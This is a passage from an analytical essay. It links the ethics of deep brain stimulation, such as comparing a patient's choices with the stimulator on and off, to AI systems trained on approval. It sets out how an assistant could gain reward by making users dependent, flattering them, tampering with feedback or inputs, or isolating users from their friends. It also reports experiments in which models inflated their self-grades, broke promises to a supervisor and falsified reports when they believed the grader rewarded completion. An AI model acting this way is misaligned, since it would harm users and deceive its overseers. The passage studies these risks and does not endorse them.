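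All these accounts give more weight to what the Parkinson's patient said without stimulation, mainly because mania had taken away his capacity to decide. They are harder to apply when a person can reason competently both before and after the change.

### When the change produces the approval

In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) imagine a patient who welcomes her new desires while the stimulator is on and asks for more stimulation. When the effects wear off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent.

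If the current makes patients approve of it whether or not it improves their lives, their approval during stimulation is no evidence of benefit. DeGrazia's requirement that patients reflect on how they came to approve helps only if the current doesn't impair that reflection. A current that made a patient like her new desires might also make her unconcerned about where they came from.

Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope raise a related objection to accounts based on endorsement. A person trying to work out which of her desires are authentic gains little from hearing that any desire she endorses after careful reflection is authentic. She wants to know which desires are her own so that she can decide which to endorse. She also has to know whether the reflection itself is authentic.

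Pugh and colleagues answer that she can check whether her judgment belongs to a coherent set of values, and whether she can trace those values back through changes that made sense to her. This is better than asking how she feels today, because the stimulation cannot have produced the part of the record that dates from before it began.

However, they concede that one person might have two coherent sets of values. Any value she used to choose between them would already belong to one or the other. They think that others could help by pointing out what is at stake, but that such cases have no easy answer.

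Gradual persuasion is a further problem for this account, and it matters more for chatbots than for electrodes. Pugh and colleagues think that changes from talk therapy are more likely to make sense to a patient than changes from a drug or an electric current. But suppose an assistant talks a user out of his friendships one at a time, each time giving a true reason that appeals to something he already values. One friend is unreliable, another drinks too much and a third never calls. Each step makes sense to him, and he may end up with coherent values and no friends. If the assistant had lied, his new beliefs would be open to challenge, but it could get the same result by choosing which truths to tell him.

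The judgment a person makes without stimulation is not always trustworthy either. The anorexic patient's horror when the current stops may be a product of her illness. Some researchers therefore call the extreme value she places on thinness pathological and discount it. Maslen and colleagues cite the objection that this is circular, because the diagnostic criteria for anorexia already treat that value as a symptom. They also note that people with anorexia often shift between wanting to gain weight and panicking at the thought, even without stimulation.

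Patients disagree about such cases. Some regard their disorder as part of who they are, while others identify only with their healthy self. Others say that authenticity does not matter and that they just want a better life. Maslen and colleagues recommend that doctors consider how stable a patient's preferences are over time, both with and without stimulation, instead of looking for one true self.

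### Does stimulation change personality?

The neuroethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have objected that the evidence for personality change under DBS is weak. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* likewise calls the ethical debates about personality "largely speculative." Sremic and colleagues point out that personality has no single accepted definition, so researchers do not agree on what to measure.

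Existing measurements disagree. *In Search of Reliable Instruments for Assessing Complex Personality-Related Changes* describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in another 35 percent. A different study by the same researchers found no change. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because if as many patients improve as worsen, the average may hardly move even though 70 percent have changed. An average can therefore be poor evidence about whether stimulation has changed a particular patient.

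It is also hard to tell what caused a change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert and colleagues, stresses that Parkinson's disease damages brain regions involved in motivation, inhibition and judgment, and that its treatments have side effects. Researchers who compare patients before and after surgery could attribute the disease's effects to the stimulator, or miss a real effect of the stimulator that the disease masked.

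Interviews provide more detail but do not solve this problem. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described changes such as irritability, impulsiveness and selfishness. One relative said that a man who had never cried at films now cried at them easily. Some changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Some exaggerated traits that had developed earlier in the disease.

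Other patients report feeling more in control of their lives. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, recruited 52 people with Parkinson's disease and interviewed them before surgery and three and six months after it. Their sense of control over their lives increased, and the increase was unrelated to how much their movement improved. They also wanted less control over the stimulator's settings, and many said this was because they trusted the clinical team. The study measured control, not personality, but it is evidence against assuming that stimulation usually makes people feel less like themselves.

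In psychiatric treatment, a change in the person may be part of the recovery. Leentjens and colleagues argue that doctors should ask whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. This question is sensible in a clinic, but it has the same circularity, because the stimulation may also affect how the patient experiences the change.

The objection is a reason not to treat the man who chose the psychiatric ward as a typical DBS patient. His case is just as instructive, though, because his doctors could restore his judgment by adjusting the current. Comparing the same person's decisions with and without stimulation also doesn't require a definition of personality.

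### Asking the patient twice

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose making such comparisons routine. They distinguish two effects a stimulator can have on medical decisions. It can determine whether a patient can decide at all, and it can change what a patient who can decide prefers.

If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to decide about a treatment, Meier and D'Sa would switch the device to the opposite state and assess the patient again. The Parkinson's patient could decide only without stimulation, but other patients may need it to decide. They give the invented example of Margaret, who has epilepsy and whose seizures make it hard to retain and weigh information when her stimulator is off.

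If a patient can decide, Meier and D'Sa would offer to ask for her decision once with the device on and once with it off. Doctors would have to wait between the two for the effects of the current to wear off, which can take up to a few hours. If she makes the same choice both times, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. If her choices differ, there is an on/off discrepancy.

Their example is Ruth, another invented patient, whose stimulator eases her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer. A simpler operation would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place, while a harder one would try to remove it. She is competent with the stimulator on or off. With it on, she understands both options but is pessimistic and does not think the harder operation is worth the risk or the long recovery. With it off, her mood lifts and she feels more confident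 about the harder operation.

Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to settle such a discrepancy. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that her stimulator is usually on and was on when her doctors first asked her.

| How to decide | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | Simpler operation | Her usual state may change after the operation |
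| Follow her latest choice | Harder operation | She may have made it in a state she is rarely in |
| Follow her earliest choice | Simpler operation | She had the least time and information when she made it |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | Unknown | She always has to judge from one state or the other |
| Change the options until she chooses the same one in both states | A new plan, if one exists | Her doctors may find none, or leave her with too little choice |

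Following the choice she makes in her usual state is practical because she will probably live with the results in that state. But her disease may later require different settings, and her old preferences might then return. Following the latest choice is close to what doctors already do, since patients often change their minds several times before treatment. Following the earliest choice would require changing the law of England and Wales, under which an earlier decision does not bind a patient who is still competent.

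Showing Ruth her earlier reasons is the most thorough approach. Her doctors would record her explanation word for word in one state, ask her to decide and explain again in the other, and then show her the first explanation. But patients often cannot distinguish the effects of the electrical current from their own reasoning. To give both states equal weight, her doctors would also have to switch the device back and show her the second explanation. She might still give two different answers. A doctor could try to judge which answer fits her life better, but most doctors do not know their patients well enough. A relative might know her well enough, but could also influence her decision.

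The surgeons could avoid favoring either state by changing the options. Perhaps Ruth would accept an operation of intermediate difficulty whether the stimulator was on or off. But the surgeons cannot invent treatments at will, and if they keep removing options until only one is left, her agreement means little.

Meier and D'Sa say the choice of approach depends on what authenticity is, so they do not recommend one for every case. They argue that a device someone has lived with for years may have become part of who they are, so the state without stimulation is not always the authentic one. They accept that competent patients may refuse the test, and warn that it suits psychiatric patients less well because switching off the stimulator could cause them extreme distress or put them in danger.

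Asking patients twice, with the stimulator on and then off, is more useful when the decision is about something the stimulator doesn't affect. Ruth is deciding about cancer surgery, and switching off her stimulator does not change her cancer. If her doctors asked her to rate the stimulator itself, switching it off would remove its benefits as well as its influence on her mood. The Parkinson's patient, for example, was lucid when he made his choice, but he could not get out of bed. Suppose 80 of 100 patients rate their stimulators highly with the current on, and 50 of those 80 still do with it off. Some of the other 30 may change their answer because the current had made them less critical, and others because their tremor has come back.

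If a patient gives the same answer in both states, the immediate effect of the current is unlikely to explain it. But she has the same memories and false beliefs in both states, so her answer may still be wrong.

### When a machine changes the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a version of the same problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues instead allow the person's preferences to change and the AI's actions to influence how they change.

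At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ and the person to a new cognitive state θ′, with probabilities:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The score for the step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state. The same person can score the same step differently in different states. The probabilities describe how the person will change but don't determine which state's scores should count, so the designers have to decide that.

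In the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing afterwards returns him to his original state. In each state, Bob has a view about every action, including those the machine takes while he is in the other state.

| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
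| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the machine acts four times. If it always does nothing, he stays as he was and gives it 10 points each time, or 40 in total. If it always shows him conspiracy theories and Bob scores each action as it happens, he gives the first action −100 and the other three 100 each, or 200 in total. A machine that maximizes the total of these scores will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

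Influencing Bob earns 100n − 200 points over n actions and doing nothing earns 10n, so influence scores higher if the machine acts three or more times. If only his final preferences count, and he applies them to everything that has happened, influence earns 400 points over four actions and scores higher than doing nothing even with only one action. If only his initial preferences count, influence earns −400 points, so the machine does not influence him.

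Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives:

| What the machine maximizes | What it does to the original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the time of each action | Influences him | Later approval can outweigh his first objection |
| His final preferences | Influences him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Can lock in whatever preferences he started with |
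| The preferences he would have had without the machine | Leaves him alone | Prevents help that would improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| His current preferences, if the machine does not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| His current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still permits influence that pays immediately |
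| One set of preferences that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | The designers have to know which set is right |
| All his possible preferences, if each rates the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would lead him back to those beliefs.

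Another example, adapted from Parfit, shows that serving a person's initial preferences can also trap him in a life he dislikes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, but the machine keeps him in it because his initial preferences favored poetry. The same happens if the machine serves the preferences he would have had without it, or looks only one step ahead.

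Two objectives avoid harmful influence in both examples. One forbids the machine to alter how a person's preferences develop. The other requires every possible version of the person to rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback of these objectives with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise. She does not want to be urged while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to urge her even when she is tired. Under both objectives, the trainer should do nothing.

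Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana but not want the machine to convert Bob. Yet the scores in the two examples are identical. A rule that uses only the scores and the ways people can change cannot distinguish the cases. It would need more information, such as whether exercise is good for Diana or whether the conspiracy theories are false.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the two versions of Bob could keep changing their scores to outweigh each other, with no natural end. If −100 understates Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could lower it to −1,000. Influencing him would then give the higher total score only if the machine acted at least 13 times. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score for conspiracy theories from 100 to 1,000, and influence would again give the higher total from three actions onward. Adding up scores from different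 versions of a person also assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which philosophers dispute.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know all the person's possible preferences and how they change, and that the machine has the option of doing nothing. Perfect knowledge makes the problem easier, so their result is more troubling for real systems, whose designers lack it. They conclude that designers have to choose between being too cautious and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

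Several of these objectives resemble Meier and D'Sa's ways of settling a discrepancy. Maximizing initial or final preferences is like following Ruth's earliest or latest choice, respectively. Requiring every version of a person to accept the result is like changing Ruth's options until she makes the same choice in both states. The Parkinson's patient chose stimulation when he was lucid, so his treatment would meet a similar requirement if he also wanted it while he was manic. But the model has no equivalent of showing Ruth her earlier reasons. Each version of Bob can score the machine's actions, but neither can explain himself to the other or change his mind after listening.

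### A conversation has no off switch

Doctors can compare a patient's choices with the stimulator on and off because most of its effects on mood and thinking depend on the current. A user can stop talking to an assistant, but stopping does not erase the memories, beliefs and habits he formed through their conversations. Nobody knows how long the assistant's influence would take to wear off, or whether all of it ever would.

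The existing evidence covers only a few effects. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, a single session had no detectable effect a month later on how much people wanted AI companionship in future. That does not show how long the effects of daily conversations over a month or a year would last. Meier and D'Sa think comparing decisions is impractical even after electroconvulsive therapy or magnetic brain stimulation, because the effects of those treatments outlast the sessions. In this respect, conversation is more like those treatments than like DBS.

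DBS is not completely reversible either. Inserting the electrodes leaves scars, and Pugh cites evidence that more than four and a half years of stimulation may reorganize the brain in lasting ways. But he distinguishes temporary effects from effects that people can control. A cold is temporary, but nobody can end it at will. Doctors can switch many effects of stimulation off and on again to check whether a patient's choice changes each time. The effects of a conversation might fade, but a company could not bring them back in the same way in the same person, because that person would remember the first conversation.

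Some of what a user gains from an assistant should not wear off. If the assistant correctly explains his rights as a tenant, he can judge its advice better than before. The company could return him to his original state only by making him forget what he learned. Ruth, by contrast, knows the same facts about her cancer whether her stimulator is on or off, so a lack of information cannot explain why her choice changes.

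A company could still ask users what they want from an assistant before they start using it, and again after they have stopped using it for several weeks. If a user's answer changed, he might have learned something, his circumstances might have changed, or the assistant might have had a lasting influence on him. If he missed the assistant badly, the break might also affect his answer, much as being confined to bed may have affected the Parkinson's patient's choice.

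## Why a system trained on approval can gain by changing the evaluator

An assistant can change its users by accident, but training on approval can also push it to change them. Suppose a user rates an assistant between 0 and 1 after each conversation. When the assistant helps him, he gives it 0.6 on average, because some of his problems are hard and some good advice is unwelcome. The assistant could instead use two conversations to make him dependent on its company. He rates both of those 0, but he rates every later conversation 1 whatever the assistant does, even though it never helps him.

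If each conversation is one step, helping earns a total of 0.6T over T steps, and influence earns T − 2.

| Steps | Total from helping | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 |

Influence earns more than helping once the relationship lasts longer than five steps, although it never benefits the user. If helping earns h per step and gaining influence takes c steps at 0, influence earns more after c/(1 − h) steps. If the assistant became helpful enough to earn 0.9 per step, influence would earn more only after 20 steps. With a strict user who gave good help only 0.2, it would earn more by the third step. Strictness therefore increases the gain from influencing a rater, even though a company might prefer strict raters because their praise is harder to earn.

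Developers often discount later rewards in training, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Over a long relationship, influence then earns more reward only if γ² is greater than 0.6, so a rating must keep more than about 77 percent of its value from one step to the next. If developers score each response separately and ignore everything that follows, slow influence earns no reward.

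Flattery can work within a single response, however, so a short horizon does not prevent it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this case. They assume that some action always produces the maximum reward of 1, that the system can take it at any time, and that honest work produces an average reward of at most r, where r is below 1. Manipulation then produces at least 1 − r more reward than honest work, however heavily future rewards are discounted.

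### Kinds of reward tampering

A reward function takes information about the state of the world and returns a score. Designers hope that the function they build matches the one they intended. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study what they call reward tampering, in which a system weakens this match by interfering with the process that produces the reward.

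A system can tamper with the reward function by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by overwriting its output. It can also tamper with the feedback that people use to train or update the function. Everitt and colleagues classify this feedback tampering as reward-function tampering too, because it changes the function. The system can also leave the function unchanged and give it false information, which they call input tampering.

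| What the system changes | Example from Everitt and colleagues | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | A game-playing agent uses a bug in Super Mario to run its own code and set its score | The assistant edits the file that stores its scores |
| The feedback that trains the function | An agent replaces its manufacturer's update with one that always gives maximum reward | The assistant makes raters fond of it, and developers train a reward model on their ratings |
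| The function's input | A self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived, then stops driving | The assistant gives the rater a false account of its work |

Induced satisfaction is usually feedback tampering, because developers train the reward model on ratings from people the system has influenced. If a company used each rating directly as the reward, the user would be part of the reward function, so changing his mood or attachments would change the function. An assistant that satisfies a user by lying about what it did tampers with the input, because he applies the same standards as before to a false account.

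Only some flattery is tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by reference to the conditions under which the designers expect the reward to match the task. If a rater has always given extra points for praise, an assistant that praises her exploits an existing weakness, which they call gaming. If months of praise make her unable to tolerate criticism, the assistant has changed how she rates. Better instructions might stop her from rewarding praise in the first case, but in the second the assistant could keep changing her after she had read them.

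Everitt and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the algorithms' task is to show people useful content, reward tampering already happens. They cite the rats that pressed levers for current in their brains, and Portenoy's patient, as real cases of tampering with a reward function. That comparison holds whether or not the current felt good, because in both cases it drove behavior that rewards such as food or pain relief would normally drive.

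### What a causal diagram can show

Everitt and colleagues analyze tampering with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the system's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, and circles represent everything else that matters. An arrow from one to another means that the one may affect the other. For the assistant and its user, two paths matter:

assistant's action → user's situation → rating

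assistant's action → user's way of rating → rating

The company wants the assistant to earn higher ratings only by improving the user's situation. But Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. In a causal diagram, this is possible only if the event lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The user's way of rating lies on such a path, so the assistant may have an incentive to change it.

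An arrow in the diagram shows that an effect is possible but does not guarantee one. The user's standards might be too firm for the assistant to change, or he might already rate everything 1, leaving nothing to gain. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. That also depends on quantities the diagram omits, such as the length of the relationship. The five-step example has the same diagram whether the relationship lasts three steps or fifty, but influence gains more approval than helping only in the longer one.

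If the company froze its scoring rule before the assistant interacted with any users, the diagram would have no arrow from the assistant's actions to the rule, and the assistant could not gain by changing it. Several training methods work by removing arrows in this way. But the diagram is only as accurate as its designers' knowledge of the world. If the company later updated the rule with new ratings, the assistant's actions could influence the rule again, even if the diagram still showed no arrow.

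Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly does the opposite. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can itself reverse the value of rocks or diamonds.

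An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, although the intended reward is −1. Walking around the user to avoid correction also counts as tampering, because the designers assumed the agent would not do this. An assistant could do something similar by discouraging dissatisfied users from giving feedback.

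### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what would happen if an agent could rewrite its own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At every step, the agent can give the box a program, which the box applies to the agent's next observation. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged.

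They compared four idealized agents, which plan perfectly and would need more computing power than any real machine has.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early success, judged by its observations | Produces observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
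| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use of the box, which would hide the world from it |

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it gains most from observations it did not expect, and its own program can provide few of those. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They support their results with arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

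For the reinforcement-learning agent, they work out how confident it must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let p be that confidence and r the average reward the agent would receive without using the box. Using the box is worth more than p, since the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, as for the helpful assistant, this threshold is about 71 percent.

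A devoted user gives the assistant a perfect score of 1 whatever happens, so he resembles a delusion box that changes only the reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent also changes only its reward and continues to receive accurate information about everything else. An assistant could therefore have a perfect score while receiving accurate information about its user's growing debts.

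An agent that already has the maximum reward can't gain more, but it can still lose reward. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter an agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. After the first two steps of the five-step example, the assistant's score depends only on whether the user stays devoted, so the assistant could protect its score by keeping him away from friends who might change his mind.

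In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied by defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose goal was its user's satisfaction would then gain nothing by falsifying its observations of the user. But it could still gain by making the user devoted to it, because a devoted user really is satisfied.

### When true and corrupted reward look the same

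An agent must recognize false reward before it can ignore it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that recognizing false reward is impossible in general without further assumptions.

In this model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and its effect can differ from state to state. There are finitely many states and actions, and the possible rewards are evenly spaced. The agent sees a state's observed reward only while it is in that state. The crucial assumption is that the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function in advance.

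The paper measures performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the truth and acted on it. The theorem shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The paper calls this a no-free-lunch theorem because no way of learning does much better than any other across all possible worlds.

Suppose an assistant acts ten times, and each time it can either help a user and get a rating of 0.6, or charm him and get a rating of 1. In one possible world, the ratings equal the true rewards. In another, each true reward is 1 minus the rating, so helping is worth 0.4 and charming is worth 0, but corruption makes the ratings the same as in the first world.

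| What the assistant does | True reward if ratings are accurate | True reward in the reversed world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charms | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Always helps | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Does each five times | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The assistant receives the same ratings in both worlds, so it has no basis for acting differently in them. Its two true rewards always add up to 10, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. Dividing its time equally halves its worst-case regret, and no other policy does better across these two worlds. The proof extends this argument by pairing every possible world with its reverse.

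The 2017 paper calls this result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem shows that anyone who learns from ratings relies on an assumption about how they go wrong, but it does not show that ratings are worthless in practice. A company whose ratings rise faces a milder version of the problem, since it could be helping more users or only charming more of them.

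Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which even an agent that tries to maximize true reward does almost as badly as possible. This happens even though corruption affects at most two states, the agent can move freely and stay in any state, and states with high true reward are common. The agent takes the observed rewards as evidence, settles in the state that looks best and never learns that the state is corrupt. If ten states are at risk of corruption, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step in the long run.

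A second source of information can solve the problem if it lets the agent learn about a state from outside that state. The paper proves that an agent can discover every true reward if it can observe each state either from somewhere known to be uncorrupted, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt, so that accurate observations always outnumber false ones. A devoted user judges the assistant from within the state it created, but his sister may see the situation from outside. Relying on the majority fails, however, if the assistant has charmed most of the observers too.

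### Does training produce a system that seeks reward?

The arguments about tampering incentives concern agents that choose actions to maximize expected reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

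Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network so that whatever computation led to a high reward becomes more likely. The network need not represent reward, just as a person can learn good table manners from childhood praise without thinking of praise at dinner. His essay covers methods that adjust behavior directly, including PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, but not systems that search for the action with the highest predicted reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

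Turner is right that we cannot infer a system's aim from knowing that developers trained it on approval. He has since conceded that he overlooked language models in one of his arguments. These models learn from text what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that a model can already do.

Training can make a system influence its evaluators even if the system has no foresight and does not aim at reward. A comment on *Physics of RL* describes how a system might tamper slightly at random, earn more reward for it, and tamper more as a result, until it does so reliably.

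The five-step example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose relationships with users last ten steps, so helping earns 6 and influence earns 8. At first, the assistant happens to influence one user in 1,000 and helps the rest. If each round of training scales the frequency of each behavior in proportion to what it earned, the odds of influence grow by a factor of 8/6 per round. After 25 rounds, the assistant influences more than half its users, and after 40 rounds it influences 99 percent. If relationships lasted only three steps, influence would earn less than helping and would become rarer.

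This calculation assumes that the assistant occasionally influences a user by chance and that training credits its early actions for ratings that come much later. In real training, one or both assumptions often fail. If influencing a user requires a long and unlikely sequence of actions, the assistant may never try it, so training can't reinforce it. A system that could foresee the later ratings would not need to find the sequence by chance.

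### Aiming at influence or being selected for it

A system aims at influence if it represents the effect its actions will have on an evaluator and chooses those actions because of that effect. It is merely selected for influence if training has strengthened behavior that changes evaluators, but the system does not choose the behavior because it changes them. An assistant that praises everyone could be either. If an assistant learned that a particular user gave lower ratings when praised, it would stop praising him if it aimed at high ratings, but would probably continue if its praise were only a trained habit.

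*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that systems with different motivations can do equally well in training. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment. If users stopped caring about praise, an assistant that praised them out of habit might respond harmlessly, while one that aimed at high ratings might look for another way to please them.

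A high rating won by flattery is equally poor evidence of benefit whether or not the assistant aimed to flatter. The assistant's aim matters more for whether a correction will last. A company that had measured the effect of a flattering habit could subtract it from the ratings, but a system that aimed at high ratings might replace flattery with something the company had not measured.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when training would favor explicit reasoning about reward. A trick that earns reward in one kind of task may be useless in another, but asking what the grader wants can help in almost any task. If that skill transfers between tasks better than task-specific tricks, training on a greater variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it was rare at first. The model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking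 about reward does not help a system do it while thinking about reward, which the paper describes as probably unrealistic. The model is useful for generating hypotheses, but it is not evidence that training works this way.

A system might also aim for something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motivations, including aiming to have training reinforce each individual action and aiming to be deployed regardless of reward. A system that aims to be deployed might gain from users' devotion even if nobody collected ratings, since a company may hesitate to withdraw an assistant that its users love.

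### Evidence from trained models

Africa and Ting tested whether small language models would exploit control over their own reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded its own answer, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

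On summaries, the Llama model's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when rewards were external and it did not grade itself. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they controlled the reward, but still by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer was clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, so learning to manipulate a reward does not always stop a model from learning the task.

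These models only had to write a higher number, which is far easier than changing a person. The experiment also cannot show whether they aimed at reward, because training would reinforce whatever behavior earned high grades whether or not they did. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested a wider range of weaknesses in four games, including opportunities for reward tampering and self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being instructed to. These results also support the claim that training selects for such behavior, but not the claim that the models sought reward for its own sake.

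In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research designed a test that comes closer to separating the two. A model that seeks reward should behave differently if its beliefs about what earns reward change. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents might claim that the automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. If each copy followed the preference it attributed to the grader, it was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

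Putting the claims into training documents has an advantage over stating them in a prompt, because a model might recognize such a prompt as a test and behave accordingly. It also matters that the grader and the users have opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that graders liked single quotation marks might use them to please users, assuming that users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model and to the original model's preference for the grader, but the result also leaves some doubt about how reliably the method identifies which party a model is trying to please.

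They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, although the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets. Preferences between those other parties changed much less, which greater obedience to authority in general would not explain.

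Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. Some documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if it learned that the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise if it learned that the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
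|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any of these documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion, so it may already have been acting as though graders rewarded completion. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. Honest behavior that depends this heavily on a belief about the grader might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading honesty.

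The results count against the idea that trained models follow habits without regard to reward, but they do not show that o3 met Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. In the promise test, breaking the promise both completed the task and earned the reward, so the model did not have to choose between them. In an example that comes closer, a user asked a late version for an odd number, stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number. The researchers say they selected such examples, so the examples cannot show how often this happens.

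Other evidence suggests that models represent graders and that this affects their behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the grader representation in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehavior in current models as increasingly resembling an effort to do well in training and evaluations, though still somewhat incoherent.

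Together, these findings make it plausible that some trained models pursue a grader's approval, at least on tasks like those they trained on. They do not show that models change the evaluator to get that approval. The o3 versions did what they believed the grader would reward, but the grader was an automatic program with no feelings that a conversation could change.

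## Approval that language models have learned to produce

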